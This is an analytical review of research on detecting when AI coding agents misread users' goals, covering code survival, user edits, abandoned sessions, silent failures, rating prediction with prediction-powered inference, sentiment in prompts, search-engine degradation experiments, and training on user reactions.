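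Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Coding efficiency was 44.3% in the April 2026 release and 59.4% in the September release. Agents may have improved in those months, but the collection also grew from 205 repositories to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

Code survival can't reveal a misreading that nobody has noticed yet. In the invented session, the web shop developer found out 38 minutes later that the invoice filter used the wrong date. If they had committed the code before then, every line of the filter would have counted as surviving.

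### Corrections of a misreading and changes of style

Suppose the filter takes up 40 lines. The developer corrects it by hand, changing one line to refer to the due date, and 97.5% of the agent's lines remain unchanged. Another developer gets a 40-line filter that works perfectly, but she renames a variable that appears on 15 lines, and only 62.5% remain unchanged. By this measure, the harmless change looks worse than the correction of a misread goal. To use edits as evidence of misunderstanding, someone has to find out why people made them.

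Early research on AI coding tools mostly counted how often developers accepted suggestions from code completion tools, which propose the next few lines as a developer types. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, found that the share of suggestions developers accepted correlated more closely with how productive they felt than measures of how long the code lasted did. But developers accept a suggestion at first glance, and an agent that changes twenty files at once doesn't give them a comparable choice for every few lines.

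Later studies track code after people accept it. *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code* (Liang, Bairathi and colleagues, 2026) collected 53,614 edits to accepted completions by 1,141 developers, with an editor extension that saved the file whenever the developer paused for one second. Developers abandoned 31% of the completions within 15 minutes. A language model sorted the edits into types and agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample of 120.

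| Type of edit | Share of edits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what the code does | 56% | Adding a method, changing the logic |
| Improving quality | 14% | Fixing syntax, adding comments |
| Customising | 10% | Renaming variables, changing values |
| Removing the completion | 9% | Deleting it or turning it into a comment |

These types describe what changed, not why. The largest includes both repairs to code that did the wrong thing and additions the developer would have made to good code. Developers tended to remove completions early, after 24 minutes on average, and to change the code's behaviour later, so many of the changes in behaviour were probably additions.

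A correction of a misread goal might not fall into the largest group. Under the labelling instructions, a change of names or values counts as customising if the logic stays the same. Replacing the issue date with the due date would probably qualify, so correcting a serious misreading would be in the same category as renaming a variable. The team also removed versions of the code that differed too much from the original completion, except for complete deletions. This kept irrelevant code out of the data but may also have excluded some of the heaviest rewrites.

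In about 88% of these completions, the developer had made no request in words and the tool had to predict what should come next from the surrounding code, so it is hard to say what would count as a misreading.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether language models could infer from a developer's first edit what the finished code should look like. On 15 problems written for the purpose, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored 0.71 out of 1. In 8 of their 12 errors, the two leading models undid the developer's edit and replaced it with their own version. The test is small, but it suggests that an edit does not always make the developer's intent clear, even to a capable model.

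Hand edits are also too common to be strong evidence of failure. According to the team's account of Google's Transform Code logs, developers edited the code themselves after 62% of the changes they accepted from the tool. Unless most accepted changes were faulty, many of those edits must have been ordinary finishing work.

### Edits during and after review

Agents also submit pull requests, which are sets of changes that other developers review before merging them into a project. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) used commit messages to sort developers' changes to these requests by purpose. Bug fixes and refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) made up 36.2% of occasional contributors' changes. Core developers mainly refactored code and improved documentation (38.5%). Refactoring and documentation changes are unlikely to involve a misread goal, but a bug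 fix might. It's unclear from a message such as "fix date filter" whether the agent misunderstood the request or wrote faulty code.

Reviewers also request changes to pull requests written by people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) compared these with pull requests made with Claude Code and found no statistically significant difference in how much revision they needed. A count of edits made during review can therefore suggest that an agent did badly only when compared with the usual amount of revision.

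Edits made after merging are even further removed from the original request. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests in 215 projects until the end of 2025. They separated assistants that a developer supervises, mainly GitHub Copilot and OpenAI's Codex, from Devin, a more autonomous agent.

| Author of the lines | Later modified, each pull request counted equally | Later modified, each line counted equally |
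|---|---|---|
| People | 34.5% | 30.1% |
| Supervised assistants | 24.1% | 23.3% |
| Devin | 38.0% | 23.6% |

Devin's code ranks as the most often modified in one column and almost the least often modified in the other, because developers changed its large contributions less often than its small ones. A single contribution made up 41.6% of Devin's lines. A company comparing two agents by code survival can therefore get opposite answers from the same data, depending on which column it uses.

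Developers typically changed merged lines about 40 days after the merge, so many of the changes must have reflected new needs. Of the commits that modified agents' code, 35.6% fixed bugs and 38.3% made improvements or added features, compared with 32.5% and 35.4% of those that modified human code. Rahman and colleagues stress that a modification does not imply a defect, and their categories don't include misread requests.

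The person who appears to have made an edit may not have written it. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), people made 87.7% of the later modifications to agents' code, but that share falls to 83.7% if commits that name a coding agent as co-author count as the agent's work. The developer may have asked an agent for the changes in those commits, so an apparent hand edit may have been another request.

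### Work that nobody commits

A developer who gives up on everything the agent produced has nothing of the agent's to commit. SWE-chat receives session logs through commits, so it misses such sessions, although they include some of the clearest rejections. Baumann and colleagues estimated how much this could matter. The recorded sessions have an average success score of 73.2 out of 100. If a share *a* of all sessions were missing and each would have scored zero, the true average would be

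73.2 × (1 − *a*)

which gives 65.9 if 10% are missing, 58.6 if 20% are, and 51.2 if 30% are. These shares are assumptions, because nobody has counted the missing sessions. Zero is also a harsh score, since a developer may learn something useful from an attempt they throw away. If the missing sessions would have scored 40 on average, a 20% share would lower the overall average to only 66.6.

Missing sessions would also affect the figures for code. If 20% of sessions were missing, and they produced as much code as the others but none of it was committed, coding efficiency would be about 48% instead of 59.4%.

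The efficiency and survival figures miss some rejections even when the developer commits code. They exclude sessions in which people wrote all the committed code, a quarter of the collection. In many of these, the agent probably just answered questions or ran commands. But a session also falls into this group if the developer deletes all of the agent's code, writes the feature by hand and commits it.

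Six of the 16 participants interviewed by Sharma and colleagues described finishing the work themselves. One said, "It's faster to do it myself than to keep prompting." Another stopped giving feedback if the system got basic things wrong more than twice, and a third participant would abandon a task that wasn't working within 15 to 20 minutes.

People who behave like this may complain once or twice about a misreading and then go quiet. Someone reading the log can't tell whether the last attempt worked or the user gave up. Some participants also struggled to explain what was wrong. One knew what they wanted but could not phrase it so that the model understood. The misreadings that are hardest to explain may therefore be among the least likely to get a useful correction. The interviews had too few participants to establish how common any of this is.

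### How much weight to give a silent exit

*TRACE* is inconsistent about how strongly an abrupt ending suggests an unhappy user. Its list of signals gives an abrupt ending the full weight of 1.0, but its section on prompts gives abandonment a weight of 0.5.

The detector multiplies each signal's weight by the language model's confidence that the signal is present, and uses the highest result as the session's score. Sessions that score at least 0.7 go on to diagnosis. If the model is 90% confident that a user abandoned the session and finds no other signal, the score is 0.9 with the first weight (1.0) and 0.45 with the second (0.5). With the second weight, abandonment alone could never trigger a diagnosis, because its score can't exceed 0.5.

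The two parts of the paper also seem to mean different things by abandonment. The examples in the prompt are messages such as "Never mind" and "Forget it", which are much better evidence of dissatisfaction than a closed window but get the lower weight.

Giving an abrupt ending full weight is hard to defend, because satisfied users also leave without commenting and developers often continue the same task in a new session. A weight of 0.5 is more cautious, but it isn't based on how often users who leave this way are dissatisfied.

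The detector's test results don't show how much weight a silent exit should get. The detector made no errors on 75 invented conversations, 60 of which contained a dissatisfied user, but a simple prompt asking whether the user was dissatisfied also made none. The designers required textual evidence for every sign of dissatisfaction in those conversations, so the test did not include users who left without saying anything. To set the weight properly, a company could ask a sample of people why they left, as *Leaving So Soon?* did for search.

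### Failures that draw no complaint

Estimating how many failures draw no complaint requires looking for failures in conversations where the user seemed content. Potts and Sudhof (2026) did this for 100,000 English chats from WildChat in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*. They call a failure visible if the user noticed it and reacted, for example by correcting the system or restating the request, and invisible otherwise.

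In the first stage of labelling, three language models tagged each turn with signals from a list of 63, such as the answer missing the user's intent or the user repeating a request. Claude Opus 4.6 then read a short report of these tags, without the chat itself, and classified whether there had been a failure and, if so, what kind.

It found failures in 63% of the chats. Of these, 79% contained only invisible failures, 12% only visible ones and 9% both. Potts and Sudhof write that a system that looks for complaints would catch just 12% of failures. But the chats with both kinds also contain a complaint, so such a system could flag up to 21% of the failed chats, though it would miss some of the problems in them.

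Even 21% is probably too low for agent sessions. In 63% of the chats, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain a complaint. Among longer chats, the invisible share of failures fell to 50%. Of the ten largest subject areas, software development had the strongest association with visible failures, perhaps because developers can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

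What the paper calls a silent mismatch is the kind of invisible failure closest to a misread goal. The system answers a different question from the one the user meant, but the answer is plausible enough that the user doesn't object. More chats had this label than had only visible failures (7,632). If the labels are right, misread goals that nobody mentioned were more common in these chats than openly reported failures of every kind.

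It is hard to know what a user wanted if they never said the answer was wrong. For that reason, Tang and colleagues discarded claims about what users wanted in such coding sessions, whereas Potts and Sudhof use a model to guess.

The reported agreement between labellers doesn't remove this doubt. Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 86% of the labels for whether a failure was visible when they read the chats directly, and on 94% when they read the reports of tags. The researchers chose the second method partly for that reason. For "walkaways", in which the user leaves with the problem unresolved and says nothing, agreement rose from 49% to 91%, and kappa from 0.16 to 0.81. Two readers of the same summary will tend to agree even if the summary is wrong. The low agreement on walkaways when the labellers read the chats suggests that a silent ending is very hard to classify from a transcript.

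The chats date from 2023 and 2024, so the researchers also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and the vast majority of failures were still labeled invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the high share of invisible failures was almost guaranteed because no user saw the new answers or could complain about them.

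The share of failures that stay invisible also depends on the user's skill with AI. For *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a language model rate this skill in about 21,000 chats from a later version of WildChat. Among the least skilled users, 24% of chats contained a failure, and 85.6% of those failures were invisible. Among the most skilled, 64% of chats contained a failure, but 22.1% of those failures were invisible.

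That means about 50 of every 100 chats had a visible failure for the most skilled users, compared with between three and four for the least skilled. Visible failures were about 14 times as common among the most skilled users, while failures of any kind were less than three times as common.

Part of this difference comes from how the model rated skill. It counted refining and questioning the answers as signs of skill and passive acceptance as a sign of low skill, so people who complained were more likely to get a high rating. The most skilled users also brought harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled.

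## Ratings by people who use agents, and how well behaviour predicts them

Web-search researchers could check what they inferred from logs against searchers' own ratings. The closest equivalent for agents comes from OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Chen and colleagues collected more than 36,000 sessions from about 15,000 people who used it for their everyday work. Users could give a star rating each time the agent stopped, and the team averaged the ratings if a session had several.

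Users gave 1,747 sessions an average rating of 4.07 stars. Only about 13% of users rated more than one session, so it is rarely possible to tell whether a low rating came from a harsh rater or a session that went badly.

### Fifteen features of a session

The team built a framework called PULSE, which predicts ratings for unrated sessions. To choose its inputs, they had language models look for patterns that distinguished high-rated from low-rated sessions. Experts then merged and refined these patterns into 15 features.

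Two of the features are the tone of the user's messages and how many they sent. One records which of eight kinds of task they were working on. Seven are faults in the agent's work: misunderstanding the goal, ignoring an instruction, too little analysis, too little testing, too little debugging, leaving the work incomplete, and adding things nobody requested. The other five record Git commands, such as those for committing or pushing code. Pushing uploads commits to a shared copy of the project, which people mostly do with work they mean to keep.

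A random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees, predicted users' ratings best, with a correlation of 0.29. Language models that read the whole session and guessed the rating did worse, with correlations between 0.14 and 0.23. Tone and pushing code were the most useful features, but no single feature was enough to predict the ratings.

A correlation of 0.29 means that the predictions account for about 8% of the variation in ratings. If ratings and predictions roughly followed a bell curve, the forest would pick the better-rated of two sessions about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its predictions are too inaccurate to determine whether a particular user was satisfied. They are even less suitable for determining whether the agent misread that user's goal, because a star rating also reflects every other fault.

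### Combining a few ratings with many predictions

Weak predictions can still help to compare two versions of an agent. PULSE uses a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced for cases where true labels are scarce and predictions are plentiful. For the average rating of one version, it is

estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

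where λ sets how much the predictions count. At λ = 0, they are ignored.

Suppose 100 rated sessions with agent A average 4.2 stars. The model predicts 4.1 stars on average for those sessions and 3.9 for 2,000 unrated ones, so the rated sessions seem to have gone a little better than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.2 + (3.9 − 4.1) = 4.0 stars, and with λ = 0.5 it is 4.1. If every prediction were half a star too high, both average predictions would rise equally and the estimate would not change. To compare agents A and B, the team makes this estimate for each and subtracts.

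The correction works because the average prediction over thousands of sessions contains very little random error. It can therefore remove some of the luck in which sessions happened to get a rating, but only the part of that luck that the model can detect. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, give the variance when there are very many unlabelled cases and λ is close to its best value:

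variance of the estimate ≈ (variance of the ratings / n) × (1 − r²)

where n is the number of rated sessions and r is the correlation between predictions and ratings. A confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, shrinks with the square root of the variance. At r = 0.29, it should be about 4% narrower, the same gain as from collecting 9% more ratings.

The gain isn't guaranteed when labels are few. PULSE uses a version of the method from *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023), which sets λ according to how well the predictions track the labels. The method is meant to always improve on intervals from labelled data alone, but Mani and colleagues show that estimating λ adds some error. For data that follow a bell curve, the method helps only if the correlation r between predictions and labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. PULSE's correlation of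 0.29 exceeds this threshold with 14 or more ratings, so its predictor should help slightly.

### Intervals that shrank by 40%

Chen and colleagues report a much larger gain. Across four comparisons, their intervals were on average 39.5% narrower than intervals based on ratings alone. By the formula above, a gain that large would require a correlation of about 0.8. Their results for three predictors show where the difference comes from.

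| Predictor | Correlation with ratings | Expected narrowing | Reported average | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.24 | 2.9% | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.27 | 3.7% | 19.0% | 1.0% to 50.9% |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 4.3% | 39.5% | 5.5% to 65.0% |

Logistic regression, the simplest of the three, performs about as well as the formula predicts. The other two do far better, although their correlations are hardly higher. The team attributes the variation between comparisons to how well the predictor fits the sessions in each. That may be part of the reason, but a 65% reduction would need a correlation of about 0.94.

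A possible explanation is that the same labelled cases were used to train the predictor and to correct its errors, which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) call double-dipping in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. A random forest can nearly memorise the sessions it was trained on, so its errors on those sessions are tiny even when its errors on new sessions are large. The calculation then overstates its accuracy. Song and colleagues show with housing data that double-dipping produces intervals that are too narrow and miss the true value too often. Logistic regression is less able to memorise, which would explain why its intervals look normal.

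This is only a suspicion. Chen and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation for their models, training on four fifths of the rated sessions and predicting the remaining fifth. If they also computed the intervals from those held-out predictions, double-dipping can't be the cause. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) describes a safe procedure of this kind, in which each labelled case is corrected only with a model that wasn't trained on it. Running the random forest that way would show whether double-dipping is the cause.

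The size of the narrowing matters because two of the team's findings depend on it. Ratings alone show that users were 7.5% less satisfied with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4 (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 13.6%). But they don't settle whether users liked Claude Sonnet 4 more than Claude Sonnet 3.7 (3.9%, from −4.0% to 11.8%) or whether showing users the agent's plan helped (5.3%, from −0.3% to 10.9%). With the predictions added, both effects become statistically significant, at 5.0% and 3.1%. If the true narrowing is about 4%, the first would remain inconclusive and the second would be borderline.

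### Sessions that nobody rated

The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Chen and colleagues compared the two groups on all 15 features and found only small differences in 14. The exception was the number of user messages, which was higher in rated sessions (rank-biserial correlation 0.32). This means that a randomly chosen rated session has more messages than a randomly chosen unrated one about 66% of the time, ignoring ties.

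So the assumption fails for at least one feature, which researchers elsewhere in this literature treat as a signal of satisfaction. Song and colleagues describe versions of the method that correct for this by weighting each labelled case by the inverse of its chance of being labelled. For example, if users rate 2% of short sessions and 8% of long ones, each rated short session counts as 50 sessions and each rated long one as 12.5.

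Weighting fails if the decision to rate depends on satisfaction in ways the recorded features don't capture. Suppose agents A and B each satisfy users in 700 of 1,000 sessions. Satisfied users rate 6% of their sessions with either agent, which gives each agent 42 good ratings. Dissatisfied users of A also rate 6% of their sessions, which gives 18 bad ratings. But dissatisfied users of B tend to close the window first and rate only 2%, which gives 6 bad ratings. Agent A then has 70% good ratings and agent B 87.5%, although they satisfy users equally often. Predictions can't fix this, because the ratings used to correct them have the same bias. Song and colleagues say more generally that every method gives biased estimates in this situation, including the simple average of the labelled cases.

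Randomly assigning users to agents doesn't remove the bias either, because it arises later, when users decide whether to rate. If users who disliked GPT-5 were more likely to leave without rating it, its real disadvantage was larger than the measured one. The similarity of the other 14 features is somewhat reassuring, but none of them measures the opinions of users who didn't leave a rating.

### Fewer messages, for better or worse

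PULSE changes one part of the agent at a time, so it also shows how behaviour and satisfaction vary together as the agent changes. The satisfaction figures in this table include predicted ratings.

| Change to the agent | Average user messages | Sessions flagged for misunderstanding | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 replaced by GPT-5 | 19.2 → 13.5 | 28% → 18% | −6.9% |
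| Plan shown to users | 19.2 → 13.2 | 28% → 22% | +3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 replaced by Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.8 → 16.4 | 25% → 29% | +5.0% |

With GPT-5, users sent about 30% fewer messages (32% in the paper's text), and the share of sessions with a code push fell from 61% to 45%. Chen and colleagues infer that people gave up earlier and didn't think the partial work was worth pushing. This is plausible, and the drop in pushes supports it.

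The paper's text also says that showing a plan increased the number of messages, and interprets this as a sign of engagement. But its table lists 13.2 messages with the plan and 19.2 without (p = 0.07). The table is probably right, because its figures for the version without a plan are identical to those for Claude Sonnet 4 in the GPT-5 comparison, where the text and the table agree.

In the table, two changes to the same agent cut the number of messages by almost the same amount, but satisfaction fell after one and apparently rose after the other. People may write less because they have given up, or because they saw in the plan that the agent had misunderstood them and corrected it at once. A company that tracked only the message count could not have told the two changes apart. Even if the plan had no effect on ratings, fewer messages would have come with lower satisfaction in one case and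 no change in the other.

In both comparisons between models, the model users preferred had more sessions flagged for misunderstanding. The difference was statistically significant between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 (p = 0.039) but not between the two Claude models (p = 0.105). Each comparison tested 13 features, so one result at that level could easily be chance. Still, ranking the models by these flags would have put GPT-5 ahead of Claude Sonnet 4, even though users preferred Claude Sonnet 4.

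GPT-5 may have understood people better but annoyed them in other ways. It did beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven coding benchmarks. But the flags for misunderstanding come from reading transcripts, and users who leave early write fewer corrections, so a model that drove people away could appear to misunderstand them less. Choosing between these explanations would require asking users of both models what they had wanted.

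### Checking behaviour against surviving code

Ratings are an imperfect standard. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a later study of OpenHands that shares several researchers with PULSE, calls user ratings "subjective and noisy". A user may rate a first impression, click by accident or find a bug the week after rating. The study instead uses two outcomes, whether a pull request was merged and how much of the agent's code survived in it.

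A language model labelled about 152,000 stretches of work for 24 features, without seeing either outcome. The list separates several things that other schemes combine. Corrections, changes of direction and requests to undo work are different features, and two more cover failures of the platform or network. The team then calculated, for each feature that is either present or absent,

difference = success rate with the feature − success rate without it

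On benchmarks where tests decide success, faults such as incomplete work or too little testing lowered the success rate by 15 to 21 percentage points. In real use, most effects were smaller and few were statistically significant. Misunderstood intent and user corrections were only weakly related to whether the code was merged or survived.

Misreadings may have done harm even though the relation is weak, because a pull request may well be merged after the agent misreads a goal, the user corrects the agent and the agent gets it right. Every stretch of work that contributed to the pull request then counts as a success, including the one with the misreading. Code survival is more specific, but the team could calculate it for only 4% of the stretches.

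The clearest signal was a request to remove or revert something, which was associated with a 13-point lower success rate, as measured by code survival. Part of this difference is automatic, because the code is gone if the agent does as asked. A request to undo work also doesn't show that the agent misread the goal.

A detector trained only on benchmarks predicted these real outcomes no better than chance. The faults that make an agent fail a test evidently differ, at least in their proportions, from those that determine whether people keep its code.

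### Sentiment in developers' prompts

Tone was one of the two most useful features in PULSE, and Nam and colleagues examined how much it can reveal on its own. They sampled 372 Google developers, who wrote about 36,000 messages to the company's coding assistant over nine weeks in spring 2025. A language model rated the tone of each message as a reaction to the assistant's previous response. This excluded the first message of each conversation, leaving 83% of the messages.

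About 7% of all messages were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. Developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 responses, or 0.6%. A positive or negative tone was therefore about 13 times as common as a button rating, but about nine in ten of the messages classified by tone were neither positive nor negative.

Two of the researchers checked a sample of about 50 messages from each category by hand. They agreed with 85% of the negative labels, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. The neutral figure matters most because so many messages were labelled neutral. If the sample is typical, the program correctly identified about 8 of every 100 messages as positive or negative and wrongly called about 23 others neutral, a recall of about 26%. With a sample this small, recall could be anywhere from 20% to 40%, but judging by tone alone would still miss most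 of the reactions that a human reader would notice.

The human readers were also guessing from the transcript, and their instructions included some of the usual assumptions. They could count a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction and an apology from the assistant as a sign of dissatisfaction, though an assistant may also apologise to a user who is wrong. They could choose "Cannot Judge" when, for instance, someone pasted an error message without comment, changed the subject or wrote something too ambiguous to judge in about three minutes. The paper does not report how often they used this label, which would give a direct estimate of how many messages contain no usable evidence even for a careful reader.

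The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings provide a more independent check. In 32 cases, a developer had rated a response and the program had also found a positive or negative tone in the developer's next message. The ratings and the tone were clearly associated, with a correlation of about 0.5 going by the published test statistic. But developers had rated about 200 responses, so in most cases either their next message had a neutral tone or there was no next message.

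Negative conversations were also longer, at about 10 messages, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. The team suggests that length is another sign of struggle, but some of the difference would arise by chance anyway, because longer conversations have more messages that could be negative. If each message after the first had an 8.4% chance of being negative, regardless of earlier messages, 23% of four-message conversations and 55% of ten-message ones would contain at least one negative message. Developers with a more negative tone in the first four weeks were slightly less likely to use the assistant in the next four (a correlation of 0.15 between average sentiment and returning), so tone seems to reflect something that lasts beyond a single message. The cause can't be identified from tone, though. "No! You forgot to handle the null case", an example from the labelling instructions,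 could follow either careless code or an underspecified request.

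## Experiments that change the system or its training

Researchers can use logs to find which behaviour tends to accompany dissatisfaction, but sessions differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell what caused the behaviour. If they make a system worse for a random half of its users, they can attribute any difference between the two halves to that change. Search companies have deliberately run such experiments, and Bing once ran one by accident.

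### The Bing bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug that gave some Bing users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads looked relevant by comparison. Bing's top long-term goals included its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by those measures.

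To explain the result, the team splits the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An experiment's design fixes the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and queries per session can change. Kohavi and colleagues want sessions per user to rise, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session is harder to interpret. A rise may mean people need more attempts, and a fall may mean they give up sooner, so the team recommends reducing this number only if people still complete their tasks.

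Suppose users average 10 visits a month with 3 queries each, or 30 queries. After a bug, they average 9.5 visits with 3.5 queries each, or 33.25 queries. Total queries rise by 11% even though visits fall by 5%.

The bug confirms that bad results cause repeated searches. It also shows that a company can't tell from the total number of searches whether its service is improving. A drop in messages doesn't necessarily mean improvement either. In PULSE's comparison of two models, users sent fewer messages to the one they liked less.

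### Forty-seven days of worse results

Song, Shi and Fu (2013), in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*, studied the effects of worse search results over a longer period. For 47 days in early 2011, they gave about half of 2.2 million users of a large search engine an older ranking algorithm, which scored about three points lower on NDCG, a standard measure of how close a ranking comes to the ideal order.

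On the first day, people with the worse ranking typed 3.66 different queries per session, compared with 3.57 in the other group. This 2.5% difference shrank to about 1% over the first two weeks, but the experiment was large enough to detect it from the start. Sessions per user, the measure that Kohavi and colleagues recommend, rose for the first three days, as if the worse ranking were better. It then declined, but the drop took almost two weeks to become statistically significant.

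The effects were small partly because many searches still had the same top three results, and people seldom look further down. The team therefore picked about 450 queries for which the top three had become much worse. They followed the people who first typed one of these queries after the third week, 5,134 in the degraded group and 5,287 in the other.

The affected people typed more queries for about a week, then fewer than the comparison group. Their number of sessions dropped by 5% in the first few days and later by as much as 20%. They also began to use the engine for easier tasks. Navigational queries, which people type to reach a particular website, rose from around 40% of their searches to as much as 64%, although the paper rescales its absolute figures for confidentiality.

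The share of queries that led to a click fell during the first week, then returned to about the level of the comparison group. Anyone who checked only clicks a few weeks later would have concluded that the problem was over, but people had stopped bringing the engine their harder questions. Users of an agent could adapt in the same way. A developer whose requests the agent keeps misreading may start giving it only simple tasks, and re-prompts would then become rarer even though the agent had not improved.

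Short-term behaviour did help to predict who would use the system less. A classifier given three weeks of data predicted whether a person would have more sessions in the fourth week than in the third with 72% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The number of sessions in earlier weeks was almost useless on its own. Clicks, session length and queries without a click were more informative.

### Searchers who compensate

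People can also make up for a bad system through their own effort. *User Adaptation* describes a 2008 experiment in which Smith and Kantor had 36 people look for good sources on 12 topics. Whoever found the most good sources and the fewest bad ones would win $40. All of them believed they were using ordinary Google. During the middle four searches, one group saw lists that began at Google's 300th result. A second group usually saw the same but occasionally got a better list, and a third group got normal results.

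Neither degraded group differed significantly from the control group in how many good sources it found or how long it took, and Smith and Kantor conclude that all three groups were equally successful. The estimates are too imprecise to establish that. After adjustment for topic, person and order, the group with consistently bad lists found 0.6 fewer good sources per search relative to the control group, with a standard error of 0.4, and the average was only 1.7. The data are compatible with no loss or with a loss of more than half. The share of bad sources among this group's choices also rose by 22 percentage points relative to the control group.

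Both degraded groups compensated by picking out a larger share of the good sources they were shown. Only the group with consistently bad lists entered queries faster, by about 0.27 a minute against an average of roughly 0.85. The group that sometimes got a better list showed no clear change, so a detector based on the pace of queries would have missed that its results were degraded. Both groups also saw the same results repeated less often. Smith and Kantor suggest that people are less likely to retype an identical query when the system is failing.

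Zhang, Abualsaud and Smucker found a clearer effect in *A Study of Immediate Requery Behavior in Search*, where they varied the position of the only relevant document in the results. The worse the results, the more likely people were to type a new query without clicking anything. Poor quality therefore causes people to ask again, but how strongly depends on the task and on how the failure appears to them.

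### Training on complaints in chats

Developers can also use people's reactions to train a model. If the reactions reflect the quality of the work, the trained model should do better by other standards too.

Liu and colleagues tested whether it helps to know what a user complained about. They took 20,000 conversations with complaints from each of their two collections and had GPT-4o-mini write a new answer to the request that preceded the complaint. They gave it only the request in one version and added the first answer and the complaint in the other. They then trained two small models on the new answers and tested those models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on WildBench, whose requests are longer and more complex.

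| Source of complaints and model | MT-Bench, request only | MT-Bench, with complaint | WildBench, request only | WildBench, with complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised the score in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and lowered it in all four on WildBench. The team suggests that WildBench requests are clear and well specified, and that training on complaints teaches a model to infer unspoken wishes instead of following the request closely. Some complaints contain a wish that the user left out of the first message or did not yet have when writing it. A model that learns to fulfil such wishes in advance may give the next user things they don't want.

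A comparison of the LMSYS answers supports this explanation. An automatic judge that saw only the original request preferred the answer written with the complaint in 19% of cases. When the judge also saw the complaint, it preferred that answer in 48% of cases, which is still no better than a tie.

The complaints also did not identify the most useful requests for training. On WildBench, training on new answers to randomly chosen requests worked at least as well as training on new answers to requests that had drawn complaints. The team also tried KTO, which makes a model more likely to give answers that drew praise and less likely to give answers that drew complaints. KTO improved Mistral's MT-Bench scores but lowered Vicuna's WildBench score from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS data and to 24.3 with WildChat data.

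### A model that predicts reactions

Peng and colleagues got better results by training a reward model, a program that scores answers so that another model can learn from the scores. Theirs predicts how the user will react to an answer on a scale from 1 (rejection) to 4 (clear satisfaction). The score is the expected reaction:

reward = 1 + P(reaction above 1) + P(reaction above 2) + P(reaction above 3)

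If these three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the answer scores 2.6.

To test the reward model, the team had Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, write eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts during training. The reward model picked the best and worst answers to each prompt, and training made the best more likely and the worst less likely. The average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The same training with a conventional reward model reached 60.4. The largest gains came on two benchmarks that approximate human preferences, but accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems also rose, from 83.6% to 87.9%. A more pleasing tone can't explain the gain in mathematics, so the users' reactions must have contained some information about the quality of the answers.

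When the team scored answers that Llama had written before training began, the average reached only 58.6. They suspect that the model's own answers grew less like these as training changed it. They also found that, with the same amount of data, reactions from ten times as many people produced a better reward model. This makes sense if people differ in how readily they complain, because each person's habits have less influence in a larger group.

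The team's correction of the 572 unfair complaints about refusals strongly affected the reward model. With the corrections, a smaller version of the model preferred a justified refusal to the alternative answer in 90.4% of test cases, and without them in 28.5%. The errors had such a large effect because they all concerned refusals and all biased the model against them. The corrections also reduced the model's preference for helpful answers to harmless requests from 97.0% to 72.0%.

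### Training on developers' reactions

*The Verification Horizon* applies the idea to coding agents. The Qwen team compared three ways to train a model on 535,737 labelled turns. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to imitate all responses equally. Reweighting gives a response a weight of 1.2 if the user reacted well and 0.8 if the user reacted badly. The third method, Span-KTO, also trains the model away from responses that drew complaints.

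For each response S that drew a positive or negative reaction, Span-KTO calculates

r(S) = Σ [log π(token) − log π₀(token)]

where a token is a short piece of text, π is its probability under the model in training, and π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original. The value rises as the model becomes more likely to write that response. Training pushes r(S) above a running average if the reaction was positive and below it if the reaction was negative. The push fades once r(S) is far from the average, and the model imitates responses with neutral reactions as usual.

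Span-KTO did best on all five benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which uses tests to grade solutions to real software problems, it solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On one of the company's internal benchmarks, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Since SWE-bench scores don't depend on how users react, they are fairly independent evidence that the reactions contain useful information.

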